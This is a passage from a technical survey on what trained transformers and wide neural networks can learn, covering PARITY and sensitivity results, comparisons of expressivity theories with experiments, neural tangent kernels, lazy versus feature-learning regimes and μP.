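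Chiang and Cholak proved in 2022 that a transformer with layer normalisation can compute PARITY for inputs of every length. A similar construction uses the positions to measure the number of ones. Its input has m positions, numbered from 0, with a start marker at position 0 and k ones among the remaining bits.

1. An attention head with equal weights gives every position the value k/m.
2. At position i, three ReLU units compute ReLU(u − 1/m) − 2 ReLU(u) + ReLU(u + 1/m), where u = (k − i)/m. The result is 1/m at position k and 0 at all other positions.
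3. A second attention layer averages these results, counting even positions as positive and odd ones as negative. The outcome is 1/m² if k is even and −1/m² if k is odd.

The signal always has the correct sign, but with 1,000 positions its size is only one millionth. Layer normalisation can magnify it to full size if it is allowed to divide by a very small number.

Trained transformers do not come close to this. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on PARITY with 65,536 random eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, so each appeared about 256 times in the training set, and training went through the set eight times. Across five runs from different random starts, the networks classified between 49.7% and 59.1% of their own training examples correctly. Guessing gives about 50%, and a lookup table with 256 rows would get every example right. Because the networks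 did not fit even the examples they were trained on, this is a failure of training rather than generalisation.

### How much of parameter space computes PARITY

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) look for an explanation in the volume of parameter space that a function occupies. They study encoders with softmax attention and require the output to be at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, where the margin ξ is the same positive number at every input length.

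Layer normalisation usually divides by √(variance + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. When ε is above zero, it also limits how much layer normalisation can magnify a small change. Flipping one bit out of N changes an average over the string by about 1/N, so the output changes by at most some constant divided by N. Beyond some length, which depends on the transformer, no single flip can move the output across the margin, so the transformer can recognise only constant functions with that margin.

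This holds for every setting of the parameters, so it is an impossibility theorem. But it rules out both PARITY and MAJORITY, and Kövér and colleagues themselves report that transformers reliably learn MAJORITY at moderate lengths. The theorem doesn't cover the C-RASP construction for MAJORITY because that construction's margin shrinks as the string grows. With four layers and a common setting of ε = 0.00001, the bound allows for magnification by a factor of about 10^20, so it doesn't constrain any string that would fit in a computer.

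When ε = 0, layer normalisation has no limit on its magnification, and the PARITY construction becomes possible. Here Kövér and colleagues look beyond average sensitivity to a function's sensitivity profile, which records how many strings of each length have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on. They prove that a transformer with random parameters has, with probability 1, at least

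N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width and L the number of layers. PARITY has no such strings. The parameters that compute it at all lengths therefore form a set of measure zero, which means that their total volume is zero.

The proof relies on the fact that layer normalisation rarely divides by a very small number. It does so only when all D entries of a vector are nearly equal, which a random bias makes very unlikely, and even less likely as D grows. In most of parameter space, layer normalisation therefore magnifies the effect of a single flip too little for it to matter in a long string.

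In experiments with four common ways of choosing random starting weights, the sensitivity profiles of untrained transformers were concentrated near zero even more heavily than the theorem requires. After training on PARITY, the networks still did not have the sensitivity profile of that function. Low sensitivity is also more typical of random transformers than of Boolean functions in general. A function chosen at random from all Boolean functions on N bits has about a 63% chance of having at least one string of sensitivity 0, whereas for a random transformer the theorem gives probability 1 at large N.

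The fact that random initialisation misses a solution is not, by itself, evidence that training cannot reach it. Suppose we fit y = wx to data generated with w = 2. A random starting value has probability zero of being exactly 2, but gradient descent gets as close to 2 as we like. Training is useful because it moves parameters to values that random choice would almost never produce.

Kövér and colleagues argue that if learning started with a probability distribution over parameters and updated it on the data by Bayes' rule, a set that started with probability zero would keep probability zero. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. A similar conclusion follows for gradient descent if we assume that no training step maps a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. After any finite number of steps from a random start, the parameters would then almost surely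 be outside the measure-zero set, so the trained network would get PARITY wrong at all sufficiently long lengths.

But this theorem doesn't explain the failure at eight bits, because it also covers FIRST, the function that returns the first bit. FIRST has sensitivity 1 at every string, so like PARITY it has no strings of sensitivity 0 and occupies zero volume. Yet the transformers in the same paper learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths.

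The difficulty is again the phrase "sufficiently large." For a transformer with width 256 and four layers, the formula gives about N^26.9 strings. At N = 100 this is more than 10^53, but there are only about 10^30 strings of that length, so the guarantee cannot have taken effect at that length, and it cannot do so before N is about 207. The theorem also does not imply that solutions have zero volume at any one length. If some parameters compute PARITY on all eight-bit strings with a small margin, slightly different parameters normally do so too, and together these fill a region of positive volume.

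A better explanation for short strings probably involves the gradient. Hahn and Rofin argued in 2024 that when a function is very sensitive to its input, a transformer that computes it is very sensitive to its parameters, so solutions lie in narrow, isolated minima of the loss. PARITY is also completely uncorrelated with any function that ignores even one of the bits, a property similar to that of the tall tent stacks in the depth separation proofs. Computing only part of the answer therefore does not reduce the network's loss.

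### Seven theories against trained transformers

Altabaa and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison of such theories with practice. For each of seven theories, they worked out which tasks should be easy or hard for transformers, proving new theorems where existing results didn't settle the question. Their suite has 19 kinds of task. Some are functions of a whole string, such as PARITY and MAJORITY, and some depend on two or three positions. Others involve adding binary numbers, matching brackets, or finding edges and paths in a graph. In the "k-hop induction" tasks, one goes back to the previous occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol just after it, and does this k times.

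There were three kinds of test:

- For in-distribution learning, they trained a four-layer transformer on up to 65,536 examples of one input size, between 8 and 256, and tested it on new examples of the same size.
- For length generalisation, they trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using three network sizes and nine positional encodings, which makes 27 configurations.
- They also gave the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three solved examples each and with reasoning switched off.

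A task counted as solved if accuracy reached 90% in at least one of five runs, which is a generous standard. Accuracy was adjusted for guessing on most tasks. The table shows how many predictions agreed with each test, and its last row adds a crude rule for comparison.

| Theory | A task is easy if… | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | masked hard attention can do it | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
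| AC⁰ | fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates can do it | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates can do it | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | a counting program can do it | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Massively parallel computation (MPC) | many small machines can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
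| Bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO) | a fixed amount of information about the first part of the input is enough to finish from the rest | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Call everything hard | never | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

No theory fits the whole pattern. C-RASP does best on the small transformers, even though it leaves out lookup by content, which is a large part of what attention does. On the language models, all seven theories do worse than the rule of labeling everything hard.

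Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. In the in-distribution test, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57%). This is partly because 11 of the 19 tasks were hard, so random guesses of "hard" would have been right 58% of the time and guesses of "easy" 42%. But the "hard" predictions still beat guessing by more, 27 percentage points compared with 15.

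This is roughly what one would expect from the theorems. An "easy" prediction usually rests on a construction, and nothing guarantees that training will find it. For TC⁰ there isn't even a construction, because the theorem shows only that transformers cannot solve anything outside the class. A task inside TC⁰ counts as "easy" only because nobody has excluded it. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately graded the abstract models rather than the narrower formal claims, which is reasonable if people use the models as guides to practice. However, most of the nine wrong predictions based on TC⁰ in the first test therefore do not contradict any theorem.

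Some theories also wrongly predicted that certain tasks would be hard. Three theories that allow only hard attention, or only a limited flow of information, class MAJORITY as hard, yet small transformers learned it and generalized to longer strings. C-RASP classes one-hop induction as hard because the task requires lookup by content. The transformers learned this task too, and in 5 of the 27 configurations they generalized to inputs eight times longer than any in training.

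### The right prediction for the wrong reason

A theory can correctly predict that a task is hard for transformers but give the wrong reason. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all class PARITY as hard because their idealised transformers cannot express it. But the real transformers failed even on eight-bit strings, which a small lookup table could handle, and on their own training data, so the obstacle was optimisation. Of the seven theories, only the Sensitivity theory concerns learning, and only it attributes the failure to optimisation.

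The clearest case is Edge Existence, a task that gives a list of the edges in a graph and asks whether a particular edge is among them. Star-free and C-RASP predict that this is hard, and the small transformers did fail. Altabaa and colleagues then changed the training by putting the question before the list and labelling every edge as a match or not, instead of labelling only the final answer. The same architecture then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%, and one configuration extended it to graphs of 256 nodes. The expressivity limits in the two theories cannot have caused the original failure, because the same architecture could do the task.

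Two-hop and three-hop induction are a similar case. C-RASP has no lookup by content, so it correctly predicts that these tasks are hard. But the transformers had learned a single hop, so they could look up by content and had only failed to learn to chain the lookups.

Even when theories agree that a task is hard, their agreement doesn't show why transformers fail at it. Every applicable theory classes searching for a path through a graph as hard, and the transformers failed at it. However, they failed on graphs with only eight nodes, and the theorems are about what happens as graphs grow without limit.

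The positional encoding mattered in ways that none of the seven theories covers. For matching one type of bracket with unlimited nesting, one run of one of the 27 configurations handled inputs of up to 256 bracket pairs. That network had no positional encoding apart from a start marker, and C-RASP's bracket-counting program doesn't need one either. The network may have learned to count brackets the same way, but one would have to look inside it to find out.

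"Hard" here means hard to learn within a training budget of 2,048 steps and at most 65,536 examples. On binary addition, accuracy was still rising with more data. The language models behaved differently from the small networks. They failed on MAJORITY at length 128, a task small transformers learn easily, but succeeded on Edge Existence. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. This is consistent with the theorems about intermediate tokens, but those theorems don't show that a model would learn to use the tokens well.

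### A trivial language that gets harder to learn

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found a similar gap with SpamLang, a much simpler language than PARITY. Every SpamLang sequence consists of one repeated symbol, so the next token is always the same as the last.

The experiment concerns the final layer of a language model, which converts a hidden representation of D numbers into one score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. V is usually much larger than D, and theorists have long known that this restricts which combinations of probabilities a model can express. The restriction does not affect SpamLang, because Godey and Artzi prove that even D = 2 is enough to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size. One can place the tokens at equal distances around a circle, so that a hidden representation pointing at a token gives it the highest score. Multiplying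 all the scores by a large number then pushes that token's probability towards 1. The proof allows a factor of any size, but with two dimensions and 131,072 tokens, neighbours on the circle are so close together that reaching a probability of 99% takes a factor of about five billion.

They trained a transformer with D = 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings, on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. With small vocabularies, it learned the language at most learning rates. As the vocabulary size V grew, the transformer became more sensitive to the learning rate, and with the largest vocabularies it did not converge properly at any rate they tried. The model trained with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol perfectly in a sample, but the one trained with 131,072 soon produced mostly wrong symbols.

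Godey and Artzi attribute this to the training signal. The errors in the output form a list of V numbers, which the final layer compresses into D numbers before they reach the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Llama 3 and three other model families, this compression removes 95 to 99% of the size of the gradient. The loss may be less harmful than that figure suggests, because the earlier layers still receive the exact gradient for their parameters. The lost part corresponds to changes in the scores that the earlier layers could not make while the final layer stays the same.

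The amount of training data was fixed, so a symbol that appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary appeared about 300 times with the largest. Because one symbol fills a whole sequence, those 300 appearances came from far fewer sequences. Some of the difficulty may therefore be that the model had seen too little of each symbol. Either way, the proof that SpamLang is representable holds for every vocabulary size, so it doesn't distinguish the models that learned the language from those that didn't.

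### In defence of impossibility results

Impossibility theorems, unlike constructions, limit what trained networks can do. For example, the problem of finding the final order of five cards after a list of rearrangements is complete for a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth with about log n bits of precision can solve this problem for lists of every length without intermediate tokens. An engineer who needs this ability has to change one of the assumptions, for instance by letting the depth grow with the input or by allowing intermediate tokens.

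The theorem is certain, but it has no definite consequence for lists of any particular length. A large enough transformer may handle every list of up to 50 rearrangements without contradicting the theorem. A network that fails on lists of ten fails for some other reason. The theorem also doesn't describe what a trained network does instead, such as which shortcut it uses on the lists it gets right.

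### From constructions to learnability

Some recent work tries to turn constructions into statements about learning. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, start from a C-RASP program and the small "teacher" transformer that runs it. A wider "student" transformer contains a copy of the teacher if certain of its parameters take the right values, and the rest are free. Call the number of constrained parameters M, and let each parameter take one of Q possible values. A random student then behaves exactly like the teacher with probability at least Q^(−M). From this they derive that

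(M ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

training examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. M grows in proportion to the student's depth times its width, whereas the total number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the bound improves on one that simply counts parameters.

The result, however, depends on a learning procedure called "guess and check", which draws all the parameters at random, tests them on the training examples, and repeats until it finds a set with no errors. The program for balanced brackets has seven operations and nine variables. For a student with seven layers, a width of 100 and 256 possible values per parameter, M is at least about 67,000, and the bound requires about 7 million examples to get the error below 5%. The guaranteed rate of success is so low that the expected number of guesses could have 160,000 digits. The result shows that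 simple programs occupy a relatively large share of parameter space, so a random network that fits the data will probably generalise. It does not cover gradient descent, and the paper reports no experiments.

In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) do analyse gradient descent, but on a much smaller problem. The task is to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol s, and the network has to learn from examples which symbol that is. Their transformer has one attention head, with one attention weight and one output weight for each of the d symbols in the alphabet. Weights that solve the task are easy to choose by hand. The attention weight for s is set so high that s receives almost all the attention whenever it occurs. The output weight for s is 2, the other output weights are 0, and a fixed bias subtracts 1. The output is then close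 to 1 if s is present and is −1 if it isn't.

They prove that training only one of the two sets of weights cannot learn this task for every choice of s. Starting with equal attention, taking one gradient step on the attention weights and then training the output weights also fails to learn it for every s. The network does learn the task, with on the order of d ln d examples for a fixed tolerance, when one gradient step on the output weights is followed by one on the attention weights and the output weights are then trained to completion. The order matters even though the architecture and the construction are the same in both cases. When they trained both sets of weights together, the output weights also began to single out s before the attention weights did.

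In this case gradient descent ends up near the construction, so the construction also describes how the trained network works. Showing this required a separate analysis of the training steps, even though the network has 2d parameters and a single line of code could solve the task.

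## When infinitely wide networks learn features and when they do not

Capacity theorems do not cover training. Since about 2018, theorists have also proved many results about which function gradient descent reaches from random initial parameters. In many of these proofs, the width n, the number of units in each hidden layer, goes to infinity to make the calculation manageable.

Physicists often simplify problems in the same way, by treating something large as infinite. Simon and colleagues compare infinite width to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many molecules, yet works well for a bottle of gas. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, measures the simplification by how many numbers it takes to describe a random network's outputs on N inputs. In general, that count can grow exponentially with N. At infinite width, one number for each pair of inputs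 is enough, or about 500,000 numbers for 1,000 inputs.

Whether the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network learn anything depends on how one takes the limit. In the best-known results, these layers learn nothing.

### Small changes that add up

Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√n) [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)]

Suppose all the weights start at random values with mean 0 and a typical size of 1. The n terms in the bracket have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √n and the output is about 1. By the central limit theorem, the output for any x follows a bell curve across random starts. The outputs for several inputs follow a joint bell curve, and mathematicians call this kind of random function a Gaussian process. Neal described this limit in 1996, and others later extended it to deep networks.

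Now take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of about 1.

1. The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x)/√n, and with respect to wᵢ it is aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x/√n. Both are about 1/√n in size, so each weight moves by about 1/√n.
2. A move of 1/√n in one weight changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n.
3. Gradient descent picks the sign of every move so that they all push the output the same way. Nothing cancels, and n changes of 1/n add up to about 1.

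With n = 10,000, a typical weight moves by about 0.01 while the output moves by about 1, which is enough to fit labels of ordinary size. The activation of a typical hidden unit also changes by only about 0.01.

Because the weights hardly move, the derivatives hardly change either. One can therefore replace the network by its tangent at the starting parameters θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

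This tangent approximation is linear in θ, though still nonlinear in x. Its error is about n × (1/√n)² × (1/√n) = 1/√n, so it shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider. Training is in the lazy regime when the network stays close to this approximation.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

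where the sum runs over all the parameters θₚ. Suppose that the loss is half the average squared error on N training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and that the steps are very small. Then the output at any x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K(x, xᵢ) [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

where this sum runs over the examples. Each example pulls the output at x in proportion to its own current error and its similarity to x, as measured by K.

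This equation holds for a network of any width, but it is hard to solve because K normally changes during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that as the hidden layers get wider, K at the start of training approaches a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the size of the initial weights. K then stays constant throughout training. Their proof that K stays constant requires a smooth activation function. For ReLU, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a fully trained and sufficiently wide network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, the method that results from solving the equation with K held constant.

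For the network above with ReLU units, normally distributed starting weights and inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel is

K(x, x′) = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / 2π

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. It equals 1 when the inputs are identical, about 0.47 when they are 60 degrees apart, about 0.16 at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose that the network's output starts at 0 everywhere and that we train it on a single example with the label 1. After training, it outputs 0.47 for an input 60 degrees away from that example and 0.16 for one at right angles to it. With N examples, one has to solve N linear equations to get the predictions, but still doesn't have to train a network.

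Unlike the universal approximation theorems, this theorem is about training. Jacot and colleagues showed that for inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel of their networks (which do have biases) is positive definite if the activation function is not a polynomial, which is the same condition as in Leshno and colleagues' theorem. When the kernel is positive definite, gradient descent from a random start will fit any labels on any finite set of distinct inputs.

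The theory also predicts the order in which a network learns. The training error splits into components, each shrinking as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. Jacot and colleagues computed the largest rates for 512 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The largest two were 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the network should learn the first component about 42 times faster than the second. The first component is almost a constant function, so the network gets the overall level of its output right before it learns to tell digits apart.

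In another experiment with small networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps with 500 units per layer, but stayed almost the same with 10,000, as the theorem predicts.

### Why a lazy network has no learned semantics

Suppose that a hidden unit in a very wide lazy network responds to dogs' heads after training. Training changed its activation on any picture by only about 0.01, so it must have responded to dogs' heads before training, by chance. The similarity between the hidden representations of two pictures, which is an average over all the units, also hardly changes. A layer may well have semantics of a sort, since even random features can correlate with categories, but training did not produce them, so there is nothing about them for a theory of learning to explain.

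The weights below the output layer still contribute, and in the ReLU example they account for half of K(x, x). Jacot and colleagues point out that the changes in individual activations shrink as the layers get wider, but their collective effect remains significant. The output weights produce that effect by adding up thousands of tiny changes, even though no single unit comes to respond to anything new.

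In one sense we understand such a network completely. It predicts by adding up weighted similarities to its training examples, and we can write down the measure of similarity before training starts. But this explanation doesn't involve learned features such as edges, wheels or dogs. Roberts even compares infinitely wide networks of this kind to networks with no hidden layers.

### A Bayesian version of the same result

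Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, reach the same conclusion without gradient descent. They treat the random starting distribution as a prior, a statement of how probable each network is before any data arrive, and update it with Bayes' rule. Write z for the values in the last hidden layer on all the inputs, and y for the training labels. Then

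p(z | y) = p(z) × p(y | z) / p(y)

Given z, the outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activations with random weights. Their probabilities depend on z only through averages over the units, namely the average product of a unit's activations on two inputs. When there are infinitely many units, the law of large numbers gives these averages the same value for practically every z. So p(y | z) equals p(y), and the formula reduces to

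p(z | y) = p(z)

Roberts and Yaida show that in an infinitely wide network, the posterior for the representation in every hidden layer equals its prior, whatever the labels are. They call this "somewhat tragic", because people build deep networks in order to learn representations. They therefore return to networks of finite width n, where the labels change the last hidden layer by an amount proportional to 1/n.

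### Dividing by n instead

There is another way out that keeps the width infinite. Both of these results assume that the network divides the sum over its units by √n. Suppose that it divides by n instead:

f(x) = (1/n) [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)]

Each derivative is now about 1/n. With a learning rate of about n, each weight moves by about 1, and the output moves by about n × 1/n × 1 = 1. For n = 10,000, the approximate sizes are as follows.

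| | Dividing by √n | Dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Change in each weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |

The weights now move by as much as their starting size, however wide the network is, and the hidden activations change with them. In this rich regime, even infinitely wide networks learn features. Raising the learning rate to 10,000 in the network that divides by √n would not have the same effect, because its output would jump by about 10,000 in a single step.

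Theorists call the limit of networks that divide by n the mean-field limit. The idea is to stop tracking individual units and describe the whole population by a density ρ(a, w), which gives the share of units with weights near a and w. The output is the average of aσ(w·x) over this density. During training the density flows like a fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ), where Ψ(a, w) = average over the examples of [f(x) − y] aσ(w·x)

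Each unit moves downhill on Ψ, and the other units influence it only through their joint effect on the output f. The equation is nonlinear because Ψ changes with ρ, so one usually can't solve it by hand as one can with a constant kernel. Even so, Chizat and Bach showed in 2018 that this kind of training reaches the lowest possible loss in the limit if the starting weights are diverse enough.

### Laziness comes from scale

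Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that lazy training comes from the scale of a model's output rather than width itself. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large number α makes its training lazy, as long as the output starts near 0.

The effect appears even in a model with one parameter, f = α(w² − 1), which starts at w = 1 and is trained until its output reaches 1. The model can represent this target exactly whether α is 1 or 100, but α changes how far w has to move. With α = 1, w moves to about 1.41, and the slope of f with respect to w rises by 41%. With α = 100, w moves only to about 1.005 and the slope rises by half a percent, so the tangent at the start approximates f very closely.

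For squared loss, their criterion is that training is lazy when

κ = (distance from the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1, with all three measured at the start. In the example κ is 1/(2α), so it falls from 0.5 to 0.005. Width enters because it changes the scale. If a network with one hidden layer multiplies the sum over its n units by some factor α(n), it becomes lazy whenever n × α(n) grows without limit. The factor 1/√n gives √n, which does grow, whereas 1/n gives 1.

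### A student that finds the teacher's features, or doesn't

Chizat and colleagues tested this by training a network, the student, to reproduce the output of a smaller ReLU network, the teacher, on points spread evenly over a sphere. The teacher has three hidden units with random weights. The student's initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ². Multiplying all the student's weights by λ multiplies its output by λ², so a large τ acts like a large α. To make the student's output start at exactly 0, they paired each of its hidden units with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign.

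The two-dimensional experiment, in which the weights can be drawn, used 20 student units and 15 training points. With a small τ, the student's weights moved a long way and ended up pointing in the teacher's three directions, while with a large τ they barely moved and still pointed in all directions. The training loss was close to zero both times, so the fit to the training data alone does not distinguish the two students.

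The students did differ on new data. In 100 dimensions, with 50 student units, 1,000 training points and ten repetitions, the error on new points rose with τ and then levelled off at exactly the error of the tangent model. Stopping training early might have lowered the lazy students' error, so Chizat and colleagues also recorded the lowest error each student reached during training, and the lazy students still did badly by that measure.

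The next experiment used 100-dimensional inputs and varied the student's width, n. With its output divided by √n, the student became lazier as it got wider and did poorly on new data. With the output divided by n, its error stayed fairly close to zero even when the student was wide.

In a further test, the 50-unit student was trained on fresh data at every step, so it could not overfit. With a large τ, it still got stuck at a substantial error. Fifty units can easily represent a three-unit network, so a perfect solution existed, but it was too far from the starting point for lazy training to reach.

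Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment with a 200-unit student network and changed only the multiplier on its output. When the multiplier was 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. When it was 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

### Deep networks and the maximal update parameterization

With several hidden layers, each layer can have its own scale and learning rate. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied only the scale of the last layer's weights, setting them to about α/√n. As the width n grows, a fixed α gives the lazy limit, and an α that shrinks as 1/√n gives the mean-field limit.

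*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) considers every scheme in which the multipliers, the size of the starting weights and the learning rate scale as powers of the width. Under some of these schemes training is unstable, and under others the network never changes from its starting point. The paper proves that every other scheme has either a kernel limit, in which the hidden representations stay fixed, or a feature-learning limit, but not both. The usual scheme has a kernel limit when the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable.

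The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is the scheme in which every layer learns as much as it can without diverging as the network widens. Between two hidden layers of width n = 10,000, each weight starts at about 1/√n, or 0.01. The weighted sum of 10,000 inputs is then about 1, because terms with random signs mostly cancel. The changes made by gradient descent line up with the activations of the layer below and don't cancel, so a change of 1/n, or 0.0001, in each weight changes the sum by about 1. In the lazy limit, each weight changes by only about 0.000001 and the sum by about 0.01.

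In μP, a weight between hidden layers changes by about 1% of its starting size while the hidden representation changes completely. Small weight changes in a large network therefore don't show that it learned no features, and checking whether it did requires looking at the activations.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter. Engineers use these optimisers to train most large models. The paper also notes that pretraining does not help in the kernel-like regime. Pretraining on one task usually helps with another because the hidden layers carry over what they have learned, but in this regime they learn nothing.

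### How kernel predictions do on real networks

Chizat and colleagues also trained two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with seven or eight times the usual number of channels per layer. They trained each one once normally and once with its output multiplied by ten million, which makes it lazy.

| Network | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
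| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks lost about 30 percentage points. Even older methods that learn only the final layer on top of random or hand-designed features did better and scored 82 to 84%.

I would not put all of that gap down to the missing features, to be blunt about the table.

The lazy networks also failed to fit about 40% of their training images, although they had far more parameters than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to components of the error that shrink extremely slowly, so part of the problem is optimisation. They note that *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* reached 77.4% accuracy with a kernel-type method and a specially designed architecture, which is much better than 61.7% but still well below the normally trained networks.

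Chizat and colleagues accept that standard networks become lazy when all their layers are wide enough, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

Tasks that depend directly on the hidden representation give clearer evidence. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* computed the infinite-width limit of μP for Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, and for Omniglot, where a network has to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the μP limit outperformed the kernel limits and finite networks. Word2Vec is trained to produce the hidden representation itself, so a kernel limit, which leaves that representation random, is of little use.

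According to Simon and colleagues, tangent models often overestimate how many examples a network needs. When the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods do.

Lazy training may still be a good description of fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model a little further on a new task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning takes place close to the tangent regime. The pretrained network already has rich features, and staying close to it preserves them.

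### Choosing a learning rate on a small network

Wide-limit theory has been most useful to engineers in setting learning rates. A network of width n is ordinarily written with no factor in front of the sum and with output weights that start at about 1/√n. The derivative of the output with respect to each output weight is about 1, so a step with learning rate η changes the output by about ηn. A learning rate that suits a width of 100 is therefore about 100 times too large for a width of 10,000.

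In μP, a given learning rate has roughly the same effect on the activations and the output at every width, so an engineer can look for a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues count this transfer among the ways theory already helps practitioners. Engineers still have to check by experiment that the transfer works, because the existence of a limit doesn't guarantee that a small network is close to it.

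### Whether finite networks approximate infinite ones

Roberts and Yaida treat a real network of width n as an infinitely wide one plus corrections in powers of 1/n. They find that the size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width, r = L/n. When r is close to 0, the infinite network is a decent description, but hidden representations hardly change during training. When r is small but not negligible, the first correction is enough to describe the network, and it includes some representation learning. When r is much larger than 1, the network behaves chaotically and differs greatly from one random start to the next. A network with 50 layers of 10,000 units has r = 0.005, and Roberts and Yaida say that most networks in practical use have fairly small ratios.

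In this account, feature learning is a side effect of finite width and fades as networks get wider, whereas in μP it is just as strong at infinite width. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because they start from different scalings. To test which one fits a given way of training, one can train the same architecture at several widths and measure how far the hidden activations move.

A finite network can therefore approximate several different infinite networks. Increasing depth adds more possibilities. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to a running total, one can scale each layer's contribution by 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in these two limits, and that it is not yet clear which is more important to study. Transformers can also grow in the number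 and size of their attention heads and in the length of their input.

We also can't predict which features a network will learn just from knowing that it is in the rich regime, because the features depend on the data. Theorists can work them out in some simple cases. For example, if the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input, the first layer's weights grow along those directions. Nobody can do this yet for photographs or text, partly because nobody has a simple mathematical description of such data.

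## How one function can be computed in different ways inside

The theories of infinitely wide networks mostly describe which function training arrives at. Even if we knew a particular network's output for every possible input, which is more than any of these theories provides, we would still know very little about its hidden representations. A network with eight weights is enough to show this.

### Eight weights that change nothing

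The network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with no activation function or biases. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into the hidden representation h = W₁x, and a matrix W₂ turns h into the output. If W₁ is an invertible matrix Q and W₂ is its inverse Q⁻¹, the output is Q⁻¹Qx = x, so the network returns its input unchanged, whatever Q is.

In the "plain network", Q is the identity matrix, so the hidden representation is a copy of the input. In the "stretched network", Q = diag(10, 0.1), so the first layer multiplies the first input number by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the output layer reverses this scaling.

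| Item | Input and output | Hidden, plain network | Hidden, stretched network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |

In the plain network, C is at distance 1 from both A and B. In the stretched network, C is 0.1 from A and 10 from B. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layer would probably conclude that the stretched network barely distinguishes A from C. With Q = diag(0.1, 10), they would conclude the same about B and C.

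If Q is a rotation, all the distances stay the same, but what each unit responds to changes. After a 45-degree rotation, one hidden unit responds to the sum of the two inputs and the other to their difference. So the input-output function does not determine what a unit responds to or which items lie close together.

More inputs would have told the two exclusive-or networks described earlier apart, but no input can tell the plain network from the stretched one.

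### An elephant in the hidden layer

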